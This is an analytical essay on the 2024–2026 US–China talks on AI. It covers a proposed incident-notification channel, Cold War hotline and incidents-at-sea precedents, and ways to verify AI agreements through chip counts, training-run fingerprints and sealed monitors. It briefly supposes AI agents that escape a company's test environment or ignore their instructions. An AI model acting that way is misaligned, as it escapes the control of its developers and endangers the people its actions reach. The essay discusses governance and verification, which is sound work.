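The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the meeting more warmly but confirms that the dialogue stalled after Donald Trump took office in 2025.

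MacCarthy and Schonander date its revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that he and Xi had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The agreement to talk is the only part that both governments confirmed. According to the Fudan analysis, Bessent's emphasis on terrorists and criminals gave the two countries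 a common threat and avoided the question of what they might do to each other.

The September agreement was more specific. On the 20th, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. By the 26th, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

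It is harder to establish what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase does not appear in the Chinese government's account. Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term and uses it for AI in general, so the discussion could have been about almost any aspect of AI. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on military operations.

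### How the two governments' accounts differ

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
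| Washington, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI always under human control, and more communication about safety risks |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September wording from both governments, which is nearly identical. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI throughout. The difference is small, but the governments did not give the same account even of the name they had agreed to use.

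The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general remark about human control but mentions neither a promise about military operations nor the incident channel. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, because Chinese summaries of such meetings leave a lot out. But if Washington later accused China of breaking the promise, Beijing could reply that it had never made one.

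Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, noticed something similar in May, when Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity helps leaders reach agreement but makes it harder to judge later whether one of them has cheated.

China also sees the bilateral talks as only part of governing AI globally. When asked in September whether they would be enough, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

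### Whether the dialogue and the channel exist in practice

China and the United States have probably held at least one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held a "first dialogue" on AI during their September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That would explain why both governments called the November session the "next exchange".

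There is no public confirmation that the November session took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due on 17 November. Officials may have met in private, or may count the Shenzhen summit as the session.

The channel seems to be further behind. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that there was no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report.

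Both projects depend heavily on trade officials. This helps because Bessent and He Lifeng's teams meet often, and the September talks were their eighth round. But it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, which went ahead anyway. The next test may come soon, because the September extension of the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), though BigGo Finance says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

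### The hotline and other Cold War precedents

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link.

During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was entering the war.

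Johnson could do this because he knew what his aircraft were doing. A president might know nothing about an AI agent that had left a company's test environment. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records. A faster link between the two governments would not have shortened that delay. The channel therefore also needs rules that make companies look for incidents and report them to their own governments.

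A less famous agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, is a closer match. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and risk war. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The United States and China could adopt similar duties for AI, to warn each other of an incident and to try to shut the system down. The hard part is deciding which AI failures count as incidents. A missing nuclear weapon obviously counts, because armies keep a careful count of them, but a large AI company runs millions of agents that fail in small ways every day.

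The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 covered the everyday behaviour of Soviet and American warships, which had been following each other closely and had sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and to signal what they were about to do. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. Neither navy had to give up any ships, and both kept following the rules even in years when relations between the two countries were very bad.

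This looks like an attractive model for AI because it made competition safer without trying to end it. But it worked partly because of features that AI incidents lack:

- Both crews could see the incident and knew whose ship was whose. The victim of an AI intrusion may not know which country the system came from.
- Captains obeyed orders. An agreement can tell developers what their agents may do, but the dangerous cases are those in which an agent ignores its instructions.
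- Both navies caused incidents and suffered from them. American companies are behind most of the AI incidents known so far, so the United States would have to make most of the confessions. China could say that an incident involving one of its downloadable models was not its to report.

China's record with crisis channels is another reason for caution. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military talks, including meetings about safety at sea. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withdraw such channels to show its displeasure when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want them.

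Regular use might make this less likely. In the late 1980s, Washington and Moscow opened risk reduction centres, where staff worked day and night and mostly exchanged routine notices, such as those about missile launches. An AI channel could carry weekly test messages and reports of minor incidents, so that staff who already knew each other could pass on a serious warning without needing a leader's permission.

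A working channel for reporting accidental intrusions would also create a new way to cheat. A spy agency could steal the files it wanted and then falsely report the intrusion as an accident, giving up access it no longer needed. Investigators should therefore give a warning less weight if it comes after the intruder has taken something valuable.

### How much checking a promise needs

States can act on a promise without being certain that their rival will keep it. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, a state should join a pause if it is at least 79% confident that its equally capable rival will pause too. This threshold applies to a state that considers a disaster twice as bad as a safe win is good. Inspections can provide some of that confidence.

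Suppose a state starts with confidence *p* that its rival is honest. Inspectors would catch a cheat with probability *d* and never accuse an honest state. After they report finding nothing, the state's confidence should be:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If *p* is 50% and inspectors would catch three-quarters of cheats, a clean report raises confidence to 80%, which is just enough. If they would catch only a fifth, it rises to 56%, and the state should keep racing. The true effect of inspections is probably larger, because a rival that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat. But real inspectors will sometimes accuse an honest state, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

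Inspectors also have to be quick. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the theft or diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon soon afterwards. The American lead in AI is roughly four to nine months, so if inspectors needed a year to discover a secret project, the honest state might not find out until it had lost the race.

Harack and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some kinds would first need a large investment in new equipment. The difficulty of verification depends very much on what a state has promised.

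### Data centres and chips

Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. Satellites can photograph their construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors can visit to count the chips. A limit on data centre size would therefore be fairly easy to enforce at declared sites.

A state that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared site. To find it, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist and where they all are, starting from the few factories that make them. Small errors in this count could hide a large project. Suppose two countries owned five million advanced chips between them and inspectors could account for 98%. The missing 100,000 would be more than twice as many as DeepSeek has, by the estimate Huxiu cites. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the missing chips would draw 200 megawatts. That would be hard to hide in one place, but twenty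 sites of 10 megawatts would look like ordinary data centres. Spreading the work out would slow a large training run, though perhaps not enough to make cheating pointless.

Starting the count would also be difficult. If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs use smuggled chips, even an honest American list would be incomplete. Nvidia's sales records would also omit most of the chips China makes for itself. Chinese AI chips made up more than 41% of the country's shipments in 2025, according to Fudan University, so China would have to open its factories to inspectors for these to be counted.

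### Training runs

A promise not to train certain models is harder to check, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a weather forecast. Training has traditionally required thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could look for it by measuring the traffic between them. That traffic is becoming a less reliable sign because in much of modern training, a model attempts problems and a program scores its answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

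Another method would have the developer save a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and the training data at regular intervals during each run. The fingerprints reveal nothing about either, but the developer could not alter the model or data later without being caught. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run to check whether the declared data produced the declared model. If 1% of the stretches were false, checking 100 would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 would give them a 95% chance.

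This is a good test of whether a record is true, but it cannot reveal a run that the developer never recorded. Inspectors would still have to find out what every large group of chips had been doing. They would also struggle to limit research into better algorithms, which a small team can do with far fewer chips. A treaty that capped training runs at a fixed size would become weaker each year as developers learned to do more with the same computing power.

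Finished models are easier to examine if their developers publish them. Anyone can download most leading Chinese models and test their safeguards, as the US government does, but China can't test the best American models this way. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to use the talks to push China into abandoning open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold it back. Following this advice would also serve Washington's own interests, since open models are one of its best sources of information about Chinese progress.

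### Why inspections can reveal too much

Each state wants to see enough to catch its rival cheating while revealing as little as possible about itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote on arms control for the Perry World House collection, analysed this problem earlier in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that its severity depends on two features of the technology. Inspectors must look more closely if military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, and they will see more unrelated secrets if the technology is built deeply into the armed forces and the economy.

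Missile silos are easy to verify because they have no civilian use, and satellites could count them without revealing much else about the Soviet Union. AI is difficult to verify because it has civilian uses too, and inspectors would have to go inside data centres to learn what the machines were doing. There they might find a company's trained models, its customers' data and work for the army. They would also learn how the building is laid out and defended, which is useful to anyone planning to sabotage it. A state that takes MAIM's threats of sabotage seriously has good reason to keep inspectors out.

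One option is a sealed device that examines a training run and reports only whether it stayed within the agreed limit. The models and data would never leave the building. But both states would have to trust the device, and recent experience with chips suggests that this will be difficult. Under American rules issued in January 2026, Nvidia chips sold to China must pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan analysis reports that this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Beijing will be more worried about an American monitor that it has to install than about a chip that it wants to buy. Washington would be just as suspicious of a monitor that relied on reports from Huawei's chips.

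The two sides could design the device together and build many copies. The host would choose one at random to install, and the inspectors would take another apart to check that it matched the design. This would make tampering riskier, though both sides might miss a hidden flaw in the shared design.

### Undeclared incidents and military decisions

A state can only partly check a rival's promise to report AI incidents. It can compare the rival's reports with its own records, but it cannot know about every incident that the rival keeps quiet about. It could still estimate how honest the rival is from the incidents it traces itself. Suppose Chinese investigators had independently traced ten intrusions to American AI systems, and the United States had warned them about seven of these before they asked. They could guess that the United States was reporting about 70% of such incidents. Ten cases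 are too few for a reliable estimate, however, and the intrusions that China failed to notice might be the ones that the United States was least likely to mention. A government may also fail to report an incident without being dishonest, because a company never told it.

A state's promise that a person will make its military decisions is the hardest to check. An armed drone looks the same whether or not it needs human approval to attack, and a software update could change that setting in minutes. A rival would have to inspect the command systems to find out, and no army would allow that. Even complete records would show only that somebody had pressed a button, not whether that person had time to think or any real freedom to refuse.

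The speed of a rival's weapons gives a little evidence of whether humans approve their use. If a fleet of drones responds to an attack within a tenth of a second, no human approved that response. But a slow response doesn't prove that a human approved it, because a programmer could make an automated system wait a minute before firing. Watching a rival's exercises would also provide limited evidence. It would show that the army had a procedure for human approval, but not that the army would follow it in a war it was losing.

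The easiest promises to believe are mostly promises to do what a state would have done anyway. The Shenzhen understanding will therefore depend almost entirely on whether each side wants to keep it, which is more likely for nuclear weapons than for drones.

### Technical exchange or binding limits

MacCarthy and Schonander accept this and want to build on it. In July 2026, they argued that the dialogue should be a regular meeting of technical experts from both governments, not a negotiation. The experts would share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's, an approach they call "parallel", borrowing the word from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. To avoid repeating what happened in Geneva, export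 controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda, and senior officials would bring experts with them.

The researchers cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. The researchers think the two sides might agree to red lines or limits on releasing models later, once they have restored a minimum of trust.

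Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would restrict China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a way to manage crises that includes red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that even this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later, the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents. They have not published any red lines, so MacCarthy and Schonander were partly right, but they underestimated what the leaders were willing to announce.

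Parallel action works well when a precaution is worth taking whatever the rival does. Both countries gain from keeping terrorists away from dangerous models, and each can test its own models more carefully without the other's agreement. Parallel action works badly when each state would slow down only if the other did. Two such states could exchange testing methods for years and still race, because neither would have evidence that the other was about to stop.

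Technical exchange is also risky, because testing whether an AI system is dangerous reveals what it can do. Experts would have to decide which results they could share without teaching the other side something harmful, and intelligence agencies would probably want a say.

The best argument for seeking limits now is that trust may take too long to develop. Amodei warned in September that a far more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they limited their missiles in 1972. They could do so with much less trust because each could verify the other's compliance by counting its launchers from space.

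Those satellites already existed, but most of the equipment for checking training runs does not, which weakens this argument. A binding limit signed this winter would cover data centres reasonably well but almost everything else badly. If one side suspected cheating but could not prove it, the agreement might leave relations worse than before.

Verification would therefore be a good subject for the technical talks. It suits MacCarthy and Schonander's approach, because neither country would have to limit anything, and a later treaty would need the results. Engineers could set up a small data centre in a third country, install monitoring devices there and take turns trying to fool them. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists ran a similar experiment, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether they could check a treaty that limited the size of underground tests.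 Their work helped bring the treaty into force in 1990, but that was sixteen years after their leaders had signed it, and engineers working on AI would have to be much faster.
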